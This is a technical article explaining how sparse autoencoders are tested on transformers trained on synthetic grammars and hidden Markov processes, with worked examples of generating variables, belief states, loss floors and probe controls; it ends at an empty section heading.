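# Testing sparse dictionaries on transformers trained on formal languages and hidden Markov processes

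## What a testbed with known hidden variables is

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it arrives at its output. A common tool is the sparse dictionary, a set of directions fitted so that each internal vector of the network is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that single directions will correspond to things a person can name, such as a part of speech. A testbed with known hidden variables is a way to check this. An experimenter writes a small program that produces strings of symbols, trains a small language model only on those strings, fits a sparse dictionary to the model's internal vectors, and compares the result with the variables inside the program. For example, the program might print brackets while keeping count of how many are still open. The count is a generating variable, meaning a quantity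 in the process that produced the data that is known to the experimenter but hidden from the model, which is trained only on the brackets.

### The model and the dictionary

The models are transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most language models since. A next-token transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, or here often single symbols) and gives, at every position, a probability for each token that could follow. It computes these probabilities using only the current token and the ones before it. Training raises the probability of the token that did follow.

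*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the inside of a transformer as a running sum. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Every layer takes its input from the vector through a linear map and adds its output to the same vector. This sum is called the residual stream, and a final linear map turns it into scores for the next token. The residual stream typically has 64 or 128 coordinates at each position in the testbeds, compared with thousands in large language models.

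The individual coordinates have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, and there may be more of these than there are coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) builds on the idea that a network can represent extra features along overlapping directions, provided that few of them are active at once. Finding those directions is an instance of an older problem, sparse dictionary learning.

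The usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network trained to reproduce the activations of the model under study. In a lighter version of the notation that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use, an SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

- encoder: z = σ(E(x − b) + c)
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + b
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

x is an activation, for instance the residual stream at one position after one block. E and D are matrices, b and c are offset vectors, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation value of one latent, the unit of the dictionary. This value changes from token to token, but the latent's decoder direction, which is its column of D, is the same for every token. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation value.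 The loss penalizes reconstruction error and, through S, the use of too many latents.

L1 and TopK are two ways to make an SAE use few latents. In an L1 SAE, S(z) is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets its weight in the loss. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Suppose four latents have the values 0.2, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. The L1 penalty is λ × 4.7, and training can lower it by shrinking the 3.1 as well as by removing the 0.2. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.1 and 1.4 at full size and drops the 0.2. Its drawback is that k is the same for an activation that needs one latent and for one that needs ten. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the work on formal languages adopted the method from that paper.

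### Why natural text has no answer key

This loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so a low loss does not establish that the latents match the variables that generated the data, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. For ordinary text, no one has a list of those variables to check the latents against. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that no one knows what a gold-standard dictionary would look like, because no one can list in advance the features that a language model's computation relies on. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as how sparse the latents are, how well they reconstruct the activations, and how easily another language model can describe them.

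A proxy can show that a dictionary is tidy but not that it is right, and it is even worse at explaining an absence. Suppose a linguist searches a dictionary for some grammatical distinction and finds no latent for it. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the cause could be the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data, or the encoder. The language model might also not use the distinction. Positive findings are hard to verify too. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) found promising structures in Google's Gemma-2-9B but had no ground-truth labels to confirm what they were.

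Earlier research on disentanglement in images had a similar goal. Researchers trained autoencoders to compress a picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it, hoping that each number would represent one factor of the scene, such as an object's position. Much of this work used synthetic pictures, whose factors were known. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that good reconstruction is not enough to identify those factors.

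Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d that have a joint density. It states that infinitely many one-to-one maps f exist for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard normals, and each mixes both of the original variables. A program that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂ could instead start from the new pair, undo the mixing, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that has only the pictures cannot be used to determine which pair the program started from, so any representation it produces mixes the factors of at least one of the two programs.

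Locatello and colleagues concluded that a method can succeed at the task only through inductive biases, assumptions built into the method that happen to suit the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without the true labels.

Sparsity is an inductive bias of this kind, so the theorem does not apply unchanged to SAEs, but how much sparsity helps depends on the conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in an idealised model, but only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two true features are almost never active at once. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries allow two different encoders to reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on a fraction of the inputs. It also gives conditions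 under which independent training runs nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the latents. Researchers can measure this agreement on any model, but it is necessary for correctness rather than sufficient, since two runs can agree on the same wrong answer.

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) argued in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* that sparse dictionaries for language should be tested on synthetic data, as image autoencoders had been tested on synthetic pictures. They trained transformers on synthetic languages and searched the SAEs for variables they expected from each language's rules.

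### Grammars, hidden Markov models and belief states

Menon and colleagues use languages generated by probabilistic context-free grammars (PCFGs). A PCFG starts from one symbol and rewrites symbols by rules, each chosen with a fixed probability, until only visible tokens remain. Suppose a noun phrase becomes a lone noun with probability 0.7 and an adjective plus a noun with probability 0.3, and the grammar has ten equally likely adjectives and ten equally likely nouns. A particular adjective-noun pair then has probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003. The word class is a generating variable because the rules operate on it but it never appears in the text. In Dyck-2, the language of correctly matched brackets of two types, the natural candidate for a generating variable is depth, the number of brackets still open. After `([()` the depth is 2.

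The tokens so far determine depth, but they usually don't determine the current state of a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves at random among a few unseen states and emits a visible token at each step. It is completely defined by the probabilities Pr(x, j | i) of emitting token x and moving to state j when the current state is i. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a three-state process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts over. Someone who joins midway and reads a single 1 cannot know whether it was the fixed 1 or the random bit.

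What a reader can have is a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states that an ideal observer holds after the tokens so far. If η(i) is the current probability of state i, the belief after token x is

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) Pr(x, j | i) ÷ Pr(x),

where Pr(x) is the total probability of x under the current belief. In the three-state example the observer starts with one third on each state. A 1 has probability 1/3 from the state that always emits it and 1/6 from the random one. After that 1, the process is therefore about to emit the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. A second 1 removes all doubt: the next token is the fixed 0.

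With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In general, the possible beliefs form a simplex, and the belief geometry is the set of points in it that an observer can reach. This geometry can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. In the same example, an observer who has read nothing, one who has read 10 and one who has read 01 all assign equal probability to 0 and 1 for the next bit, but they have different beliefs and make different predictions about later bits.

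### Known variable, unknown encoding

An easier way to know the correct directions in advance is to leave out the language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space and build each artificial activation as a sum of a few of them, with random strengths. An SAE trained on these vectors can be scored directly by the angles between its decoder directions and the planted ones. Such tests are useful. In one of them, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several SAE variants explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the method as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data built from sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model.

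But that construction builds in the assumption most in doubt. When a transformer is trained on a grammar, the experimenter knows the depth at every position but not whether or how the residual stream represents it. The model might represent depth along one direction or along a curve, or not at all, because cruder cues predict nearly as well. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which reuses the English-like grammar of Menon and colleagues, calls this setup semi-synthetic. Karvonen and colleagues claim the same middle ground for models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello, where the moves and rules determine the board position. They acknowledge that their scores depend on which board properties the researcher thought to list, and tests on grammars have the same weakness.

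How we judge a dictionary in this setting depends on whether the process has the hidden variable, whether the model represents it, and whether the dictionary exposes it.

Although the experimenter wrote the process, the same language usually allows several equivalent descriptions, as Menon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and a network could keep those two totals instead of the depth. For an HMM, the list of variables has to include the belief state as well as the hidden state, because the tokens generally don't determine the hidden state.

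The standard test of whether a model represents the variable is a linear probe, a linear map fitted with labels to read the variable from activations. But a probe can succeed even when the model hasn't learned to represent the variable. Recent tokens leave traces in any transformer's activations, and those traces alone may be enough to reconstruct a belief state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) therefore distinguishes information that is merely accessible in the activations from an abstraction that the model learned and uses. An untrained control repeats the analysis on a model with random weights to show what training added.

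A missing latent counts against the dictionary only if those two links are in place. If the model never encoded depth, a dictionary without a depth latent is correct. Drawing a conclusion from a latent that is present is safer, because an SAE computes its latents from the activations alone. A latent that follows depth on fresh data therefore shows that the activations carry information about depth, but not that the model's output depends on that latent. Testing for that dependence requires an intervention such as clamping, which fixes the latent at a chosen value while the model runs.

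### Missed, fragmented and merged variables

A dictionary misses a variable when a probe can recover it from the activations but no latent or small group of latents tracks it. For example, a probe might recover the nesting depth at every bracket even though no latent's value changes with depth.

A dictionary fragments a variable when several latents each cover part of its range. For example, one latent might be active at depths 1 to 3, another at depths 4 to 6, and a third at greater depths. For a continuous variable such as a belief state, this is called tiling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures a curved structure when one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a set error. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle and has two degrees of freedom, so two latents whose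 joint values give that point have captured it. If different latents take over in different regions of the triangle, they have tiled it, however many latents there are. Bhalla and colleagues also describe dilution, in which many redundant latents are active at each point and few are specific to any region.

A dictionary merges variables when one latent responds to a combination of them. Menon and colleagues found such a latent in Dyck-2. It is active on all brackets at depth 0 but, at depth 1, only on the first opening bracket and every closing bracket, so it combines depth with whether the bracket opens or closes.

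These faults can hide one another. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised latent also carries a broader property. For example, a latent for adjectives might stay at zero on one adjective because that word has its own latent. The activation still encodes the word class, but a test of the adjective latent alone would record it as absent.

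## Choosing a language and writing down its variables

The experimenter first lists the process's variables, because a test can show that a dictionary has missed, split or merged a variable only if that variable is on the list. Writing the list takes some care, even for the person who wrote the process. A quantity can matter for prediction without appearing explicitly in the language's rules, and the program that generates the data can contain a variable that cannot be inferred from its output.

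### Matched brackets

Menon and colleagues generate Dyck-2 from these rules, in which S stands for any matched string:

- S → S S, or B₁, or B₂
- B₁ → ( S ), or
- B₂ → [ S ], or [ ]

A reader can check such a string with a stack, a pile of the brackets still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the pile. Each closing bracket takes the top one off, and the string is invalid if the two are of different types. Depth is the height of the pile. For the string `([()])[]` the values are:

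| Token | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack after it | `(` | `([` | `([(` | `([` | `(` | empty | `[` | empty |

Depth determines whether a closing bracket is legal, but the type of bracket allowed depends only on the top of the stack. The full stack has many more possible values than depth does. With two bracket types, a stack of depth d has 2ᵈ possible contents, or 256 at depth 8. Menon and colleagues mention a mean depth of 8.3 in one of their cases.

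Even depth can be defined in more than one way. Counting after each token, as above, gives the outermost pair the values 1 and 0, while counting the level at which a bracket sits gives both members of the pair the same value. A latent that tracks one definition perfectly will match the other only imperfectly. Position in the string can also confound tests for depth, because depth after n tokens is odd exactly when n is odd and can't exceed n. A latent that tracks only position therefore carries some information about depth.

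Menon and colleagues expected to find depth as a variable, but their rules also make a less obvious one matter, the number of bracket groups already finished at the current level. Suppose S turns into S S with probability 0.3. (Menon and colleagues give the real probabilities only in their code.) After one finished group, another follows at the same level with probability 0.3. Two groups side by side mean that S doubled, and the row stops at two only if neither of the resulting S symbols doubles again, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So after two finished groups, a third follows with probability 0.51.

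An ideal predictor therefore tracks the number of groups it has seen at each open level, as well as the stack. The rule S → B S or B, where B is either kind of pair, would allow the same strings but make this count useless, because the probability of another group would never change. The list of variables therefore depends on the rules and their probabilities, not just on which strings are legal.

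### Prefix arithmetic

Expr, the second language, consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. An operand is a digit or another expression. The language has ten digits and three each of unary, binary and ternary operators. A token's arity is the number of operands it takes, which is 0 for digits, 1 for unary operators, 2 for binary and 3 for ternary.

The natural variable is a counter of how many more expressions the string needs before it is complete. It starts at 1, because the whole string is one expression, and each token changes it by its arity minus 1. A digit supplies one expression and so lowers the counter by 1. A ternary operator also supplies one but demands three, so it raises the counter by 2. Here is the counter along one of the unfinished strings that Menon and colleagues print:

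| Token | un2 | tern1 | dig8 | bin0 | tern2 | bin2 | bin2 | dig6 | dig7 | dig5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Counter | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The string still needs four expressions, which agrees with the published figure. (The published rules number the operators of each kind from 1 to 3 and the example strings from 0 to 2, but the count depends only on arity.)

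The ideal next-token prediction depends only on whether the counter is above 0. In prefix notation, the next token starts a new expression as long as any are missing, and the rules choose that token with the same probabilities whether one expression is missing or eight. At 0, the string ends. A transformer trained on Expr needs some way to detect that the counter has reached 0, but the next-token task doesn't reward it for distinguishing 5 from 6 at the position where the difference arises, because that difference affects only how soon the string can end.

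A network might be able to detect the end of an expression without counting. Menon and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every position where exactly one expression is missing and keeps no counter. It marks a unary operator and moves on. At a binary operator it jumps to the last token of the first operand and marks that token, and at a ternary operator it does the same with the second operand. The main difficulty is finding where an operand ends, and they consider the procedure so much more convoluted than counting that they take a latent for "one expression left" as evidence of a counter. That inference is reasonable, but the network could instead keep a separate total for each type of token, as it could for bracket depth, because the counter equals 1, plus the number of binary operators, plus twice the number of ternary operators, minus the number of digits.

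### A fragment of English

The third grammar has six word classes and these rules:

- sentence → noun phrase, verb phrase
- noun phrase → pronoun, or noun, or adjective noun, or two noun phrases joined by a conjunction
- verb phrase → verb, or verb and noun phrase, or two verb phrases joined by a conjunction, or verb phrase and adverb

Each class has ten words of its own, and no word belongs to two classes the way "run" can be a noun or a verb in English. A table of sixty entries therefore gives the class of every token without using context. A latent for adjectives may then only detect ten particular tokens. Such a latent is worth finding, but it provides little evidence about whether a dictionary can expose something the transformer computed from context.

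Grammatical role does need context, because the same noun can be a subject or an object. Menon and colleagues point out that only a verb or a conjunction can follow a subject noun, while an object noun can come before a conjunction, an adverb or the end of the sentence. In this grammar, a single bit recording whether a verb has appeared yet is enough to distinguish the two roles, because there are no relative clauses and every noun phrase before the first verb belongs to the subject.

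Conjunctions are harder because their role can be ambiguous when they appear. A conjunction that joins noun phrases is followed by a noun, an adjective or a pronoun, and one that joins verb phrases is followed by a verb. For example, "she sees dogs and" could continue with "cats" or "runs". The sentence's parse tree determines which role "and" has, but a predictor that has seen only the words so far can at best assign probabilities to the two roles.

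Menon and colleagues say that the next-token distribution after an adjective, verb or adverb depends only on the word's class. This is exactly true for adjectives, because a noun always follows them. For verbs and adverbs, the set of classes that can follow is fixed, but the probabilities can change with the number of verb phrases already joined, for the same reason as in Dyck-2.

### Hidden Markov processes

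Open questions like the role of "and" are normal with hidden Markov models. The process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit is small enough to work through completely. Its states, Z, O and R, are named after the zero, the one and the random bit they emit next.

After a single 1, the belief update gives (1/3, 0, 2/3) for (Z, O, R). Suppose a 0 comes next. Z emits 0 for certain and passes its 1/3 on to O. R emits 0 half the time and passes 1/3 on to Z. The total is 2/3, and dividing by it gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). Repeating this for every context gives the full list:

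| Shortest context | Belief (Z, O, R) | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 |

These are the only seven belief states. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) gives the same count for this process. Any third token after 10 makes the observer certain of the hidden state, and the observer then stays certain and follows the cycle. The belief state is therefore a discrete variable with seven values, and a dictionary could in principle give each value its own latent.

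Mess3 is the standard process for which that is impossible. It has three states and three tokens. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, define it by two numbers, x and α. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays put with probability y = 1 − 2x. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α, and each other token with probability β = (1 − α)/2. The 2024 experiments of Shai and colleagues correspond to x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, which gives this matrix for token 0, where each entry is the probability of making that move and emitting a 0:

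| | to state 0 | to state 1 | to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 0 | αy = 0.765 | βx = 0.00375 | βx = 0.00375 |
| from state 1 | αx = 0.0425 | βy = 0.0675 | βx = 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | αx = 0.0425 | βx = 0.00375 | βy = 0.0675 |

The matrices for tokens 1 and 2 have the same pattern with the states relabelled. In these matrices, 0.9 is the probability of staying in a state, and 0.85 is the probability of a matching token. Levinson uses the same pair of values but describes 0.85 in words as the probability of staying in a state, so anyone rebuilding the process should work from the matrices.

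Starting from a uniform belief, observing one 0 changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second 0 raises the first number to about 0.975. If the second token is 1 instead, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Every entry in the matrices is positive, so no token rules out a state, and even an endless run of 0s raises the belief in state 0 only to about 0.989. The infinitely many reachable beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. The parameters control how certain the observer can become. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the values in the 2026 paper, the same endless run raises the belief in state 0 only to about 0.82.

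### Why the hidden state is often an unfair target

The hidden state is a poor target for scoring a dictionary, even though the program records it at every step, because the tokens usually don't determine it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* quantifies this problem using a process with four hidden states and six tokens. The process has three versions, which share the same transitions between states but differ in how strongly each state is linked to particular tokens. State 1 emits its most likely token 78% of the time in the easy version and 24% of the time in the hard version.

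An ideal observer who knows every probability in the process and always names the most likely state is right 55.7% of the time in the easy version, 51.7% in the medium one and 38.0% in the hard one. No transformer, probe or dictionary can be expected to beat those figures. X's transition matrix implies that the most common state occupies about 37% of steps in the long run, so always naming that state, regardless of the tokens, would do almost as well as the ideal observer in the hard version. A latent that identified the state 38% of the time in that version would be about as good as possible, even though its accuracy would look poor.

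The belief state has no such ceiling, because it is a function of the tokens so far. An ideal predictor can match it exactly, so any shortfall comes from the transformer or the dictionary. The hidden state is a fair target only where the tokens determine it, as they do after at most three tokens in the "0, 1, random bit" process.

The experimenter also has to decide which moment the belief refers to. In X's process, a state emits a token and then the process moves. If an observer of the easy version starts with an even belief and sees state 1's most likely token, the probability that state 1 emitted it is 0.83. The probability that state 1 will emit the next token is only 0.61, because the process may have moved. X uses the belief about the state that will emit the token the transformer is predicting, since the prediction depends on that state. The update formula built on Pr(x, j | i) already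 includes the move, so it gives this belief directly. Someone who confuses the two beliefs would fit a probe to the wrong numbers at every position and might blame the transformer for the error.

### Putting processes together

Real text has many things going on at once, and there are two simple ways to imitate that.

One approach is to run several processes in parallel. In their 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues run three copies of Mess3 alongside two copies of Bloch Walk, a process with four tokens. No finite-state HMM can produce Bloch Walk, but a single quantum bit of memory is enough to simulate it. An observer's knowledge of the process is a point in a disk rather than a distribution over hidden states. The same update formula applies, but some of the matrix entries are negative.

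At each step the five processes emit five sub-tokens, z₁ to z₅, which the experimenter merges into one integer. The merged token can be z₁ + 3z₂ + 9z₃ + 27z₄ + 108z₅, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. For example, the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 become 308, and the transformer receives only that number, not the sub-tokens. Like the word classes of the English grammar, the sub-tokens can be determined from the current token alone, but the five beliefs also depend on earlier tokens.

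Each of the five beliefs has two degrees of freedom, so ten numbers describe them all. A belief over the joint state of all five parts has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 degrees of freedom, but the ten numbers determine it as long as the parts are independent. They still do if each part's parameters depend on the sub-tokens of the parts before it, a variant that Shai and colleagues also built. In another variant, a random token sometimes replaces the true one, and the observer can't tell when. Because the noise replaces all five sub-tokens at once, evidence about one part becomes evidence about the others, and ten numbers are no longer enough to describe the observer's belief.

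Levinson uses the same five-part design but gives each part its own parameters. The three Mess3 processes use (0.05, 0.85), (0.075, 0.90) and (0.10, 0.95). In Shai and colleagues' independent version, processes of the same kind are identical.

The other way to combine processes is to pick one at the start of each sequence and use it throughout, much as a document is either a recipe or a court ruling. Ray and colleagues mix two Mess3 processes with different parameters. Each sequence is a start marker followed by 127 tokens from one of the two processes, chosen with equal probability. Both processes use the same three tokens, so no single token identifies the process. Formally, the mixture is one HMM with six hidden states in two blocks, with no transitions between the blocks.

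The observer now has to work out which source is active as well as where that source is. If w is the probability of the first source, and b and b′ are the beliefs within the two sources, the full belief is the list (wb, (1 − w)b′). Each inner belief updates as if its source were the only one. The weight updates by comparing how well the two sources predicted the latest token x:

w′ = w Pr₁(x) ÷ [w Pr₁(x) + (1 − w) Pr₂(x)].

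If two coins replace the Mess3 processes, the observer only has to track which coin is being flipped. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the observer starts out considering them equally likely. After three heads and a tail, the probability of the first coin is 0.0864 ÷ (0.0864 + 0.0384), or about 0.69. The source's identity is another hidden state that is an unfair target early in a sequence and usually a fairer one later. Ray and colleagues note that some long sequences remain about equally likely under both sources, or are more likely under the wrong one.

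A sparse dictionary assumes that only a few features are active at once. The five-part process doesn't fit this assumption well, because all five beliefs matter at every token. The mixture comes closer, since one block of the belief usually shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up, but the belief within the remaining block still varies continuously in two dimensions.

### One language, several lists

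The table compares the main candidates. "Current token" means that the token at that position alone determines the variable, and "context" means that all the tokens so far determine it.

| Variable | Type | What it takes to know it | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 depth | discrete | context | no fixed limit |
| Dyck-2 stack | discrete | context | 2ᵈ at depth d |
| Expr arity | discrete | current token | 4 |
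| Expr counter | discrete | context | no fixed limit |
| English word class | discrete | current token | 6 |
| Subject or object | discrete | context | 2 |
| Role of a conjunction | discrete | sometimes not even context | 2 |
| State of "0, 1, random bit" | discrete | context, after at most three tokens | 3 |
| Belief in "0, 1, random bit" | discrete | context | 7 |
| Mess3 hidden state | discrete | not even context | 3 |
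| Mess3 belief | continuous | context | infinite, in 2 dimensions |
| Sub-tokens of the five-part process | discrete | current token | 3 or 4 each |
| Beliefs in the five-part process | continuous | context | infinite, in 10 dimensions |
| Source in the two-Mess3 mixture | discrete | not even context | 2 |
| Belief in the two-Mess3 mixture | continuous | context | infinite, in 5 dimensions |

To test whether a dictionary exposes something computed from context, an experimenter should avoid variables that can be determined from the current token alone. Studying tiling requires a continuous variable.

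The table is also only one way to describe these processes. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same stochastic process. For example, one could replace state Z with two copies that behave identically and choose between them at random. This would add a fourth hidden state without changing the output, and no amount of data could show which copy was in use. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal model, which has no such duplicate states. They also note that an HMM with an infinite chain of states can produce matched brackets. With one type of bracket, depth can serve as the position on that chain, so the "counter" and the "hidden state" are the same variable. With two types, the state has to record the stack, so a chain of depths is not enough.

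Even after redundant variables are removed, more than one list is possible. For the two-source mixture, Ray and colleagues observe that a network could store w separately from b and b′ instead of storing the products wb and (1 − w)b′. Both versions take five dimensions and contain the same information wherever both sources are still possible, but no linear map can turn one into the other, because w multiplies b. A dictionary that perfectly captured the separate variables could therefore score badly against the products.

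## Checking that the trained model holds the variable

The variables listed so far are what an ideal predictor has to track. A trained transformer may predict less well than the ideal, or may predict just as well by tracking something else, so the experimenter has to test the transformer before judging a dictionary. The four main checks are comparing the model's loss with the lowest possible loss, scoring a linear probe on fresh data, repeating the probe on a model with random weights, and repeating the same regression with only the recent tokens as input.

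### Loss against the exact floor

A transformer's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat. For a known hidden Markov model, the best possible p is the denominator Pr(x) of the belief update, so the experimenter can compute the lowest achievable loss exactly. For the process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, it depends on how much the observer has read:

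| Tokens read so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.462 | 0.231 |

The same numbers are the lowest losses that predictors using limited context can reach. A model that uses only the last two tokens can't get its loss below 0.462, however long the sequence. A transformer with that loss late in a sequence has learned something, but it can't be holding the belief state.

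*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) uses intermediate floors like these to track how a transformer learns a grammar. In the main experiment, a root symbol expands into two hidden symbols, each of which expands into two visible tokens. The transformer predicts the fourth token from the first three. The third token is the fourth's sibling, since both come from the same hidden symbol, while the first two carry information about the fourth only through the root. Summing over the hidden symbols gives two exact floors, one for a predictor that uses only the sibling and a lower one for a predictor that uses all three tokens.

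In dense grammars, where many rules per symbol have appreciable probability, the transformers learned one level at a time. The time to learn from the sibling grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, and the time to learn from the full context grew roughly as V³. Between the two, the loss stayed at the sibling floor, and at V = 48 this plateau spanned about three orders of magnitude in training steps. In sparse grammars, where each symbol uses only a few rules, the transformers learned both levels together, and the time they took grew roughly as √V.

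A dictionary fitted to a model on that plateau should have no latent for whatever links the two halves of the string. The plateau is easy to mistake for the end of training. Doubling the vocabulary of a dense grammar makes the second stage about eight times longer, and at V = 64 the models did not finish it within the training budget. More training does not always help. In grammars of intermediate sparsity, one-block transformers stalled above a floor that two-block transformers reached.

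The loss floor has to be calculated for the specific position in the sequence and the whole set of sources in the training data. Simplex, the research organisation behind most of the work on belief geometry, gives the example of 29 coins whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the coin in use is fair. After a single head, the ideal observer favours coins biased towards heads and gives another head a probability of 0.66. Its expected loss on the next flip is then 1.07 bits, compared with 1 bit for an observer who knows the coin is fair. A transformer trained on all 29 coins should therefore have an expected loss above 1 bit at this point.

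How close the model's loss must be to the floor depends on how much holding the variable lowers the loss. In the "0, 1, random bit" process, holding the belief state instead of the last two tokens lowers the loss by 0.231 nats per token, so an excess of 0.02 leaves little doubt that the model holds the belief state. If the reduction were only 0.01 nats, a model that ignored the variable completely could have the same excess.

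### A linear probe on held-out data

We can't tell from good predictions how a model holds the variable. In 2024 Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers hold it linearly. They trained transformers with four layers and 64 residual-stream coordinates on contexts of ten tokens, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the ideal belief state. For Mess3, the activations after the last layer contained a two-dimensional plane in which the points reproduced the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

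A regression with 64 inputs can overfit, so they also fitted the map on 20% of the data and scored it on the other 80%. The error was about the same. They also shuffled the belief states among the model's inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with those inputs. The regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. So one can't find the fractal in just any cloud of points by choosing a suitable projection.

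In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the plane might simply be the model's output before the final conversion into scores. In the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), different belief states can have the same next-token probabilities. RRXOR emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where each group of three starts and has just read its first bit must remember that bit to predict the third, but the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. RRXOR has 36 belief states in all.

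Shai and colleagues found this geometry only after concatenating the activations of all the layers, not in the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the belief states in this combined representation matched the true distances with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. A plausible reason is that the final layer feeds only the output, so distinctions that don't affect the next token can disappear before that layer but remain available to later positions through earlier layers.

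This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Mess3. Four layers give the regression 256 inputs, and RRXOR allows at most 512 different strings of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues show held-out and shuffled tests only for Mess3. For RRXOR, the main reassurance is that the regression error fell as the model's loss fell. Still, the result matters because researchers usually fit a dictionary to one layer. If the geometry is spread over several layers, the dictionary could miss the variable because of which layer they chose.

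A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly, even though its belief geometry is not linear.

### What random weights already provide

Tests with held-out data or shuffled labels cannot show that training put the variable in the activations, because the activations contain some information about recent tokens even when the weights are random.

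Ray and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on their mixture of two Mess3 processes. In the trained network, a linear map from the activations after the third of four blocks recovered the belief state on held-out contexts with an R² of about 0.985. In an untrained network, the R² was about 0.45. A score of 0.5 on this process would therefore have been very weak evidence that the model had learned to represent the belief state.

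The remaining gain is good evidence, because a copy of the output could not explain it either. This mixture's beliefs vary in five dimensions, while its next-token probabilities vary in only two. Ray and colleagues also report that the low-dimensional geometry is clearest when the initial weights are small, and that they found no belief representation in the first layer. Repeating the experiment with default settings, or looking only at the first layer, might give a different result.

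Training can also fail to improve the probe's results. In the four-state process of X, the belief probe did as well on untrained models and on a four-token history as it did on trained models, although every trained model's loss was within 0.02 nats of the floor.

### Recent tokens as a rival explanation

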